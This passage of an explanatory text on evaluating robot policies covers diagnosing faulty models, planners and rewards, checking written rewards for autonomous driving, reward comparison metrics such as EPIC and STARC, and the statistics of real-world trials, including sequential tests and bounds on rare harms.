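None of these measurements can detect when the model undervalues a policy that the robot never tries. With the true reward and a model that wrongly marks cell 3 as blocked, the 100-step planner predicts a return of 0.8 and earns 0.8. More planning time wouldn't change its choice, yet it loses 8.4 points. Steering the robot to the goal by remote control would reveal the error at once, because the model predicts that the robot will get stuck at cell 2.

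The more direct method is to replace one component with a better one, keep the other two and run the robot again. The real environment, or a simulator that engineers have already checked, can replace the model, and a slower, more thorough search can replace the planner. If the return improves, the replaced component was at least part of the problem.

The corridor shows how this can mislead. With the two-step planner, the true reward and the faulty model, the return is 0.8. Correcting only the model leaves it at 0.8, and so does switching only to the 100-step planner. The engineer might conclude that both parts are fine, but replacing them together raises the return to 9.2. With the two-step planner, the written reward and the correct model, the return is 9.2. Switching to the 100-step planner lowers it to −10 and switching to the true reward lowers it to 0.8, so each improvement looks like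 a mistake. If all three parts are faulty, the return is −20, and correcting only the model raises it to 9.2. The engineer then blames the model and keeps the written reward, which will fail as soon as someone installs a stronger planner.

Testing all the combinations avoids these errors. Three components with two versions each require eight tests, and five components would require 32. Because real outcomes vary, each test takes several runs, so engineers may have to test only the pairs of components they suspect of interacting.

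The method also depends on having a better version of the part being replaced. For a model, lower prediction error doesn't establish this, as the altered cartpole model shows. If a learned model was trained only on situations the old policy produced, a new planner will also take it into unfamiliar ones, so the test changes the model's accuracy as well as the planner. The reward is the hardest part to replace, because when a robot's true reward is hidden, there is no correct version to install. People can compare the policies that different written rewards produce by judging the outcomes of a limited number of runs, but the comparison applies only to the planner and model used in those runs.

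## How can the written reward be checked?

A robot's designers can check the reward function they have written even when the true reward is unknown. The function gives a number for any run, including runs that no robot has made. Before training anything, the designers can work out the returns of a crash, a detour and a cancelled trip on paper and compare them with what people want.

### Eight checks for driving rewards

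Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and reward) for automated driving. They studied ten of these publications closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

| Check | What it looks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Clear in 13 of 19 publications, arguable in 2 more |
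| Preference order | A worse run that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The collision rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | All 9 rewards tolerated more collisions than drunk teenage drivers have |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that raises its return | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but not to the formula | No count |
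| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained policy looked good | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning that something may be wrong.

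To check for a loophole, engineers take a run that contains the bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. In the corridor example, this check would have revealed the bonus that let pacing earn a higher return than walking straight to the goal. The subtle case in the driving papers was a racing car that was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track, so it always stayed there and missed the best line. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already removed the more obvious loopholes by tuning the rewards.

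Missing attributes are common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving papers whose rewards omit passenger comfort. Many rewards also subtract the same amount for every collision, whether the car bumps something at walking pace or hits a pedestrian at speed. Redundant attributes are hard to fix. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car, but the first also covers injuries and the second also covers wear. Deleting either term would lose something, so the designers have to separate out the shared part.

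### How reward weights imply a tolerance for collisions

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. One reward they examined came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes scores about 501 points and the parked car scores none.

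A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too many crashes. The risk check measures the tolerance by finding the mix of successful drives and crashes that scores the same, on average, as staying parked. Isele and colleagues published a suitable example in 2018, a reward for crossing road intersections. The car loses 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues assume a path of 20 metres, 4 seconds for a successful crossing and a time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then

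success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the share of successful crossings at which driving and staying parked score the same:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835

Any policy that crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its crossings therefore scores better than a parked car. At 16.5%, where the two score the same, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 5.06 crossings for every crash and drives half a path on the crossing that ends in the crash, so it drives 5.56 paths of 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per collision.

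Solving the same equation for the penalty gives 90 points for every kilometre that the car should drive between collisions. A standard of one collision per 1,000 km would need a penalty of 90,000 instead of 10. The tolerance also depends on details that look unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. For intersections with a blocked view, the same researchers used a limit of 60 seconds. A parked car then loses 3 points instead of 1, and the tolerance becomes one collision every 47 metres. Readers therefore cannot work out a reward's collision tolerance if the paper omits the time limit.

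The most cautious of the nine rewards allowed about one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The medicine robot's reward has the same weakness. A clean trip returns 86, a trip with a contact returns −414, and never leaving the pharmacy returns 0, so sending the robot out scores better than keeping it in as long as it hits something on fewer than 86/500, or 17%, of its trips.

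The collision penalty in the true reward should reflect the risk that people accept, however skilled the policy currently is. One objection is that a realistic penalty would teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

### Reward shaping and its safe form

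Many of the driving rewards included terms for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Adding such terms to the true reward is called reward shaping. Shaping speeds up learning, because the learner gets feedback long before it reaches a destination, but it can change which policy is best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers may not notice this, because learning gets faster even as the best achievable result gets worse. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

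Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, leaves the best policy unchanged. The function Φ might measure closeness to the goal, for example. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this is harmless in a task that never ends. With γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

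Without discounting, a potential-based shaping reward must add up to the same total along any two routes between the same two states, which gives designers a quick test. One of the reviewed rewards subtracted 0.25 for each lane change. This penalty cannot be potential-based, because a car that moves out and back collects 0.5 less than a car that stays in its lane.

When a run ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and can change the ranking of policies. In the corridor, using the cell number as Φ adds 4 points to a run that ends at the goal and subtracts 1 from a run that ends at the charger. The ranking stays the same there because the goal already has the higher true return. But if the charger were worth 12 instead of 1, the true returns would be 11.8 for the charger and 9.2 for the goal, and shaping would reverse their order by changing them to 10.8 and 13.2. Setting Φ to zero wherever a run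 can end prevents this. Even then, the guarantee covers only the ranking of policies, and a planner with limited foresight may still choose differently with shaping than without it.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms until their learning algorithm produced satisfactory driving. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and situations used for the tuning, much as the bonus for forward steps in the corridor suited only the two-step planner. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, so the reward is used in conditions where nobody has observed its effects. The reward also favours the algorithm used for tuning, which makes comparisons with other algorithms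 unfair.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) names overfitting and invalid task specifications as two ways in which designing rewards by trial and error leads to bad rewards.

Some tuning is legitimate. Designers can freely adjust a separate shaping term, which is only a training aid. They can also correct the reward when a robot's behaviour shows that they misunderstood what they wanted. If the pharmacy sees its robot squeeze past a wheelchair and adds a penalty for that, the written reward moves closer to the true objective. But raising the arrival bonus because the robot learns too slowly changes the task to suit the algorithm.

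### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also hide errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues imagine a shopper who likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. A robot whose learned reward ranks apricots first, durians second and plums last will buy apricots while the shop has them, but will buy durians instead of plums when they run out.

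Comparing the two reward functions number by number does not work either, since harmless rescaling can make them look very different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can also have almost identical values but rank policies in opposite order, if one is a tiny positive multiple of the true reward and the other is the negative of that multiple.

Gleave and colleagues therefore remove the harmless differences before they measure anything. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward R by

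R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γK

where M(s) is the average reward for a step from s with a randomly drawn action and next state, and K is the average of M over randomly drawn states. The terms with M contain the same potentials as R(s, a, s′) with opposite signs, so any potential-based shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions (steps from one state to the next) and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale and constant offsets. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for opposite rewards.

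In a simulated maze, this distance revealed a flaw in a learned reward that had not shown up in the training maze. Three learned rewards had distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.55 from the true one. Policies trained on them had true returns between −6.6 and −7.0, close to the −6.0 of a policy trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies on these rewards in a variant of the maze. The two closer rewards still led to returns of −6.5 and −7.0, but the distant one led to −28.5.

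EPIC draws the next state without regard to the state before it, so it also evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was not trained on anything similar, so its values for these transitions are likely to be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment, so most of the transitions it evaluates are at least roughly possible. In two simulated environments, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. To use it, engineers need a transition model and have to assume that the environment will behave in much the same way after deployment.

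STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes shifts of reward among an action's possible next states, which leave its expected reward unchanged. Its distance d is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁, and suppose that another reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

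for some constant U. The left-hand side is the true loss from following R₂'s ranking, and the bracket is the gap between the best and the worst policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, at least when states and actions are finite in number. EPIC has neither bound when the loss is measured against that gap. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

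Estimating the distance from samples weakens the guarantee. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a potential-shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still put all four rewards tested in the expected order.

All of these methods need the true reward as a reference. Researchers have it when they test a reward-learning algorithm on a simulated task, but the pharmacy doesn't. If the pharmacy had the true reward, it would use that as the written reward. It can still compare two candidate rewards. If their STARC distance is zero, the pharmacy can use either one. If the distance is large, engineers can look for runs that the two rewards rank differently and ask people which run is better.

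### A small average error can hide a bad policy

Engineers often test a learned reward by measuring its average error on recorded runs. Skalse and colleagues note that a low error only shows that the reward is accurate on data like the test data, and that training a policy on the reward changes which situations occur.

Suppose the pharmacy has records of 1,000 trips, with known outcomes between 0 and 1. The robot took the high street on 999 of them, where the true and learned rewards are both 0.8. On the other trip it crossed a building site, where the true reward is 0 but the learned reward is 1. The learned reward's average error on these records is only 0.001, so it looks accurate. But a policy trained on it crosses the building site every time. That policy earns a true reward of 0 instead of the 0.8 it would have earned on the high street, and the learned reward's average error on its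 trips is 1.

If a route makes up a fraction q of the test data and the average error is ε, the error on that route can be as large as ε/q. To be sure the error on the building site is below 0.05, the pharmacy would need an average error below 0.00005. A larger test set with the same mix of routes doesn't change this ratio. If the data contain no trips across the site, the average error sets no limit on the error there.

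Errors in a reward's weights are no easier to interpret. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) consider a robot whose user gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to a short path and a smooth one. One learned reward has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and another has 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the user's. In one planning task, the first reward produces a path that scores 0.08 points below the user's ideal path, and the second produces one that scores 0.52 below. With a different destination, the first falls short by 0.17 and the second matches the ideal. Comparing weights therefore doesn't distinguish the two rewards, and ranking them by their behaviour in one task gives the wrong ranking for the other.

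They then ran three robot tasks with randomly drawn weights. The rank correlation between closeness of weights and the reward users would assign to the behaviour averaged 0.50 for a car-like robot, 0.56 for simulated driving and 0.42 for serving drinks. Rewards earned in one instance of a task predicted those in another somewhat better overall, with averages of 0.45, 0.76 and 0.80, but individual correlations went as low as −0.55. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that, in the worst case, both kinds of measure can be arbitrarily misleading. Their tasks were fairly simple, so it is unclear how severe the problem is for more complex robots. Testing in several situations helps, especially if engineers choose ones where the learned reward is likely to fail.

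### Human preferences as a reference

People who can't write down the true reward can often say which of two runs is better. The runs can be imaginary and can include outcomes that no sensor records. For example, a pharmacist may prefer a slow, shaded trip to a faster one that spoils the medicine. If the written reward ranks the faster trip higher, this one comparison shows that it is missing a temperature term.

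Preferences also limit the weights. Suppose a trip's reward is 100, less m for each minute and c for a contact. If the pharmacist prefers a clean thirty-minute trip to a ten-minute trip with a contact, c must be greater than 20m. The present weights, m = 1 and c = 500, satisfy this. But if she would also rather cancel the service than accept contacts on 5% of fourteen-minute trips, the average reward for those trips, 86 − 0.05c, must be below 0, the reward for cancelling. The present weights fail this test because c would have to be greater than 1,720. This failure can be found only by asking her about risk.

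Wilde and Alonso-Mora mention *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) as a way to judge whether a robot's behaviour matches a user's preferences without the pitfalls of comparing weights. Another approach is to count how often a candidate reward agrees with recorded human choices, but this count can be too coarse to tell a good reward from a mediocre one.

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer score that needs neither the true reward nor a policy trained on the candidate reward. The method starts with pairs of runs in which people prefer one to the other, and assumes that the preferred runs come from an expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward. From these runs, it estimates how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. It also trains a policy to imitate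 the rejected runs, then shifts it step by step towards the actions with higher estimated value. If the estimates are exact, each new policy is better than the one before. The score is the rank correlation between this order and the order of the policies' returns under the candidate reward.

They tested the score on a grid puzzle and a simulated runner, with five candidate rewards for each. In the grid puzzle, the true reward and a potential-shaped copy both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.64, a large bonus lowered it to 0.48, and a constant reward scored −0.94. Agreement with the recorded choices was perfect for all but the constant reward. On the runner, the score again ranked the rewards correctly. The estimated STARC distance did not, because it placed the reward with the small irrelevant bonus closer to the true reward than the harmless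 shaped copy was.

Two simulated tasks are limited evidence, and real demonstrators are rarely optimal. With few recorded runs, the estimated action values become unreliable, and the policies may no longer improve at every step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score supports a reward only in situations the recorded runs cover. If neither the preferred nor the rejected runs cross the building site, a reward that overvalues it could still score close to 1.

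## How many real trials are needed, and when is another one worth its cost?

Checking the reward formula on paper can expose a bad formula before training, but it can't show how often the robot delivers usable medicine. To measure that, the pharmacy has to send the robot out and record the actual outcome of each run. Each run uses resources, and because chance affects the outcome, one run is only weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

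### What a trial consumes

Most of the cost of a laboratory trial is staff time. An operator resets the objects, starts the robot, watches for dangerous movements and scores the result. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that short tasks, such as picking up a block, take about one minute per trial, including the reset. At that rate, the paper's 2,331 trials took about 39 hours.

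Trials outside the laboratory take longer. For *RoboColosseum* (2026), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who compared pairs of policies 5,699 times at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. The evaluations took six weeks. If all 30 operators worked forty hours a week, that is about an hour and a quarter of staff time per comparison. The true figure is lower because the six weeks also included separate trials on 20 fixed tasks.

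Switching to another task or place adds a cost. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the total cost as the sum of trial and switching costs. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes of staff time and moving the robot to another district takes an hour. Six deliveries that alternate between two districts take 60 + 5 × 60 = 360 minutes, while three in one district followed by three in the other take 60 + 60 = 120 minutes. Anwar and colleagues assume that a trial costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, but they acknowledge that a failure can cost more, for example when someone has to clean up spilled milk.

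A bad policy can also damage the robot or hurt someone. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues describe how a specially trained evaluator tries each newly submitted policy first, ready to intervene. Scoring a run may cost more than the run itself, as when the pharmacist has to test the contents of a box.

These costs keep samples small. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting.

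### What twenty trials can show

Suppose policy A delivers usable medicine in 14 of 20 trials and policy B in 17 of 20. The observed success rates are 70% and 85%, but the true rates could be quite different. The exact 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible true rates, are 46% to 88% for A and 62% to 97% for B. The lower end of A's interval is the success rate at which 14 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 14 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

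The two intervals overlap so much that A could easily be the better policy. To tell true rates of p_A and p_B apart, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For true rates of 70% and 85%, n = 7.84 × 0.3375/0.0225, or about 118 trials per policy. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials.

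Snyder and colleagues' rule of thumb for a single policy is that the 95% interval extends about 1/√n to either side of the observed success rate, provided that n, the number of trials, is at least 36 and the observed rate is between 25% and 75%. The margin is therefore about 10 percentage points with 100 trials and 5 points with 400.

The pharmacy also has to decide whether a policy meets its standard of 98% usable deliveries, with at most a 5% chance of approving a robot that falls short. A test that allows no failures needs 149 deliveries, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Allowing one failure raises this to 236 deliveries. The pharmacy must choose between these tests in advance, because extending the test after a failure would give an unfit robot another chance to pass.

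A test this strict also rejects many good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 99% meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 149 deliveries without a failure. More trials, with a suitable number of permitted failures, would let more good robots pass without approving more bad ones.

### A protocol that makes trials comparable

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the robot will work. Physical experiments easily violate this assumption. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes two shirt-folding policies that succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both policies always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. If one policy had by chance received more of the easy starts, it would have looked much better than the other.

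Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend testing every policy from the same starting arrangements, using marks on the table or a reference photograph overlaid on the camera image. This also reveals changes in the laboratory. One shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same four. At the old success rate, the chance of eight failures in a row was less than 1 in 4,000, so something in the surroundings had probably changed.

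Evaluators should alternate between the policies in one session, so that changes in daylight or wear affect each policy equally. They should not know which policy is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against choosing evaluators who recorded the training demonstrations, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

Someone has to define success before the trials begin. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while setting it down. Two of them counted this as a failure and the third as a success. If the definition had required the robot to set the cup down without tipping it over, all three would have counted a failure.

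A rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no questions about parts of the task, records more than the final result. In one experiment, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The weakest of three policies completed the task in only 4 of 23 trials, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and struggled only to pick it up afterwards. An engineer who knew only the 17% success rate might have discarded a policy that could already do more than half the task.

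Their example report applies these recommendations to two policies that had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. The researchers ran each policy twice from each of ten starting arrangements, spread over two days. The evaluator had no part in the training and did not know which policy was running. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and policy B in 14, so the researchers could not tell from the success rates which was better.

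The two policies failed in different ways. Policy A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early in six of its seven failures. Policy B picked up the bar every time, but in all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Policy B also moved more smoothly. When a robot delivers medicine, dropping the box and leaving it at the wrong door may have very different consequences for the patient. The report did not count collisions with other objects as failures, so its success rates are not evidence that either policy could work safely near people.

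### Blind comparisons across many laboratories

A fixed set of starting arrangements makes a comparison fair but covers few situations. Atreya and colleagues instead let evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, choose their own scenes and tasks. A central server randomly assigned them two policies, identified only by the addresses of the computers that ran them. The evaluators ran both from closely matched starting conditions, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, and explained which they preferred and why.

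To turn such preferences into a ranking, a standard method gives each policy an ability score θ and assumes that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A's ability score is 1 higher than policy B's, evaluators prefer A about 73% of the time. The ranking uses the scores that best fit all the recorded preferences. This model does not account for differences between tasks, although an easy task that both policies complete is little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty and for each policy's strengths on different kinds of task.

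One study ranked seven policies using 612 paired comparisons. As a reference, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with this reference more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Some of the agreement with the reference is expected, because the comparisons and the reference used the same scenes and tasks, while the conventional evaluation used others.

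The evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Preferences can therefore reflect qualities that a rubric omits, but they only show which policy is better, not how good either one is. The evaluators also chose their own tasks, so even an average progress score measures performance on that mix of tasks, not on the job a buyer has in mind.

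The ranking of policies can also change with the robot and the training. Nguyen and colleagues compared policies on four types of robot, from a cheap single arm to a walking humanoid. Rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.24. Rankings without extra training did not predict well how the policies ranked after each had trained on 100 demonstrations of a task. On the humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

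### Stopping early without inflating the error

Evaluators can also save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but doing this with an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals over the planned trials, stopping at the first positive result. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Adding trials to an inconclusive experiment and testing again also raises it.

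Sequential tests let an evaluator check the data repeatedly as trials are run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed one, STEP, for comparing two policies on trials that either succeed or fail. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. A program works out in advance whether to stop or continue at each possible pair of success counts. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good, and marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within a limit. This limit rises by the same amount after each trial and reaches the chosen rate at the last trial allowed.

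In a towel-folding experiment with 50 trials per policy, two policies had success rates of 56% and 92%. The sequential test STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the chosen maximum number of trials. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 needed by two earlier sequential tests, though it was not the fastest on every task.

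When success rates are close, every method needs many trials. One policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials, and in 59% when distracting objects were more common. None of the sequential tests could establish a difference. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting one would take about 500 trials per condition if those were the true rates, and the formula for n gives about 445.

Partial credit can shorten the experiment further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a sequential test called N-SCORE for any progress score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of X = 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by

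1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. The evaluator stops when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 every time, and ξ is 0.5, each pair multiplies X by 1.2, and X passes 20 after 17 pairs.

If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, like the return on a fair or unfavourable bet. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long they play. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. They may also adjust ξ during the trials, provided they set it before seeing the next result.

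Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded trials that compared two kinds of policy on five simulated and five real tasks. The totals below count the trials of both policies, including all trials for any task that remained undecided.

| Method | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
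| An older sequential test, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Partial credit reduced the number of simulated trials needed by about 70% and real trials by 43% to 48%. The older test did about as well as N-SCORE, so on these tasks the reduction came from partial credit and early stopping, not from the new formula. In a real apple-cutting task, 29 trials per policy were enough to tell the policies apart with partial credit, while even 50 were too few when trials were scored only as success or failure.

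However, a test with partial credit shows which policy makes more progress on average, and that policy may complete the task less often. A robot that carries the medicine nine-tenths of the way and then stops is of no use to the pharmacy. In such cases, partial credit is a proxy, useful for choosing which policies to develop further but not for approving one.

### Choosing the next trial

An evaluator can also save trials by choosing the most informative ones. Anwar and colleagues train a small model on the results so far to predict how each of several policies will do on each of many tasks. The model uses the wording of the task description, so results for picking up an apple also inform its prediction for picking up an orange.

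They then draw ten slightly different predictions for each combination of policy and task, and look for disagreement. If all ten give a success rate of 50%, the next result is uncertain, but observing it would add little information. If half give 10% and half give 90%, one trial would resolve much of the disagreement. The method divides the expected gain in information by a term that grows with the cost of switching tasks. Nine times in ten it picks the combination with the highest ratio, and otherwise it picks at random.

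Anwar and colleagues tested this by revealing the results of existing evaluations one at a time. The chosen trials generally gave better estimates of average performance than random ones at the same cost. Estimates of the full distribution of outcomes improved only marginally and inconsistently. In the published abstract, they report a "50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" at a fixed cost, which presumably refers to the error of those estimates.

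Liao and colleagues applied the same idea to a single policy in different conditions. They varied an object's position on the table, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and ran all 2,331 feasible combinations on three tasks. They then simulated evaluators limited to 100 trials, the first 30 chosen at random. After 60 to 80 trials, a model trained on actively chosen trials typically predicted the policy's score in each condition as accurately as a model trained on 100 random trials. In this study, the object's position affected the score most and the table's height least, but the height varied by only an inch or two.

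Avoiding 20 to 40 trials saves 20 to 40 minutes if each trial takes a minute, which may not justify the extra effort. If each trial takes an hour of a pharmacist's time, it saves 20 to 40 hours. Both studies replayed old results, so they don't show how much time evaluators would save in practice. Liao and colleagues also assumed that the policy always behaves the same way in the same conditions, and tested each combination only once.

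The same approach works for rankings. Nguyen and colleagues ranked policies by comparing either random pairs or pairs chosen because their order was uncertain. The chosen pairs reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairs took about 1,000.

Averaging the results of actively chosen trials can bias the estimated success rate. If the method concentrates on places where the robot might fail, the average will probably be too low. The prediction model can correct for this, but the corrected rate then depends on the model being right. A random sample needs no such model, so it is the safer basis for the final decision on fitness.

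### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

None of these methods helps much with serious accidents, because most trials contain none. If each trial has the same chance p of causing a certain harm, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the harm rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 deliveries without a serious collision, the rate of such collisions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 such deliveries in a row, which would take 300 days at 1,000 a day.

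*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

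Waymo, an American robotaxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a person at the wheel. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The same distance supports much firmer conclusions about injuries. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with 50 over that distance would have a 95% upper bound of about 63, clearly below the human rate.

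Such comparisons are fair only if the human figure comes from similar roads and weather and counts injuries in the same way. They also treat all the miles as trials of one policy. If the company changes the software every few weeks, earlier versions drove most of the miles, and someone has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as those were.

### What a test is worth

Whether to run another trial depends on whether its result could change the decision. Suppose the pharmacy believes that a new policy has a 70% chance of being fit. Deploying it gains 100 if it is fit and loses 300 if it isn't, in thousands of euros, say. Keeping the robot in the shop gains nothing. Without a test, deployment has an expected value of

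0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

so the pharmacy should not deploy. Deployment pays only if the chance of fitness is above 75%.

A test is available that 90% of fit policies and 20% of unfit ones pass. The policy is fit and passes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and is unfit and passes with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the pharmacy deploys the policy only after a pass, the expected value is

0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 300 = 45

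The chance that the policy is fit is 91% (0.63/0.69) after a pass and 23% after a failure. Since the alternative is worth 0, the pharmacy should pay up to 45 for the test. A perfect test would be worth 70.

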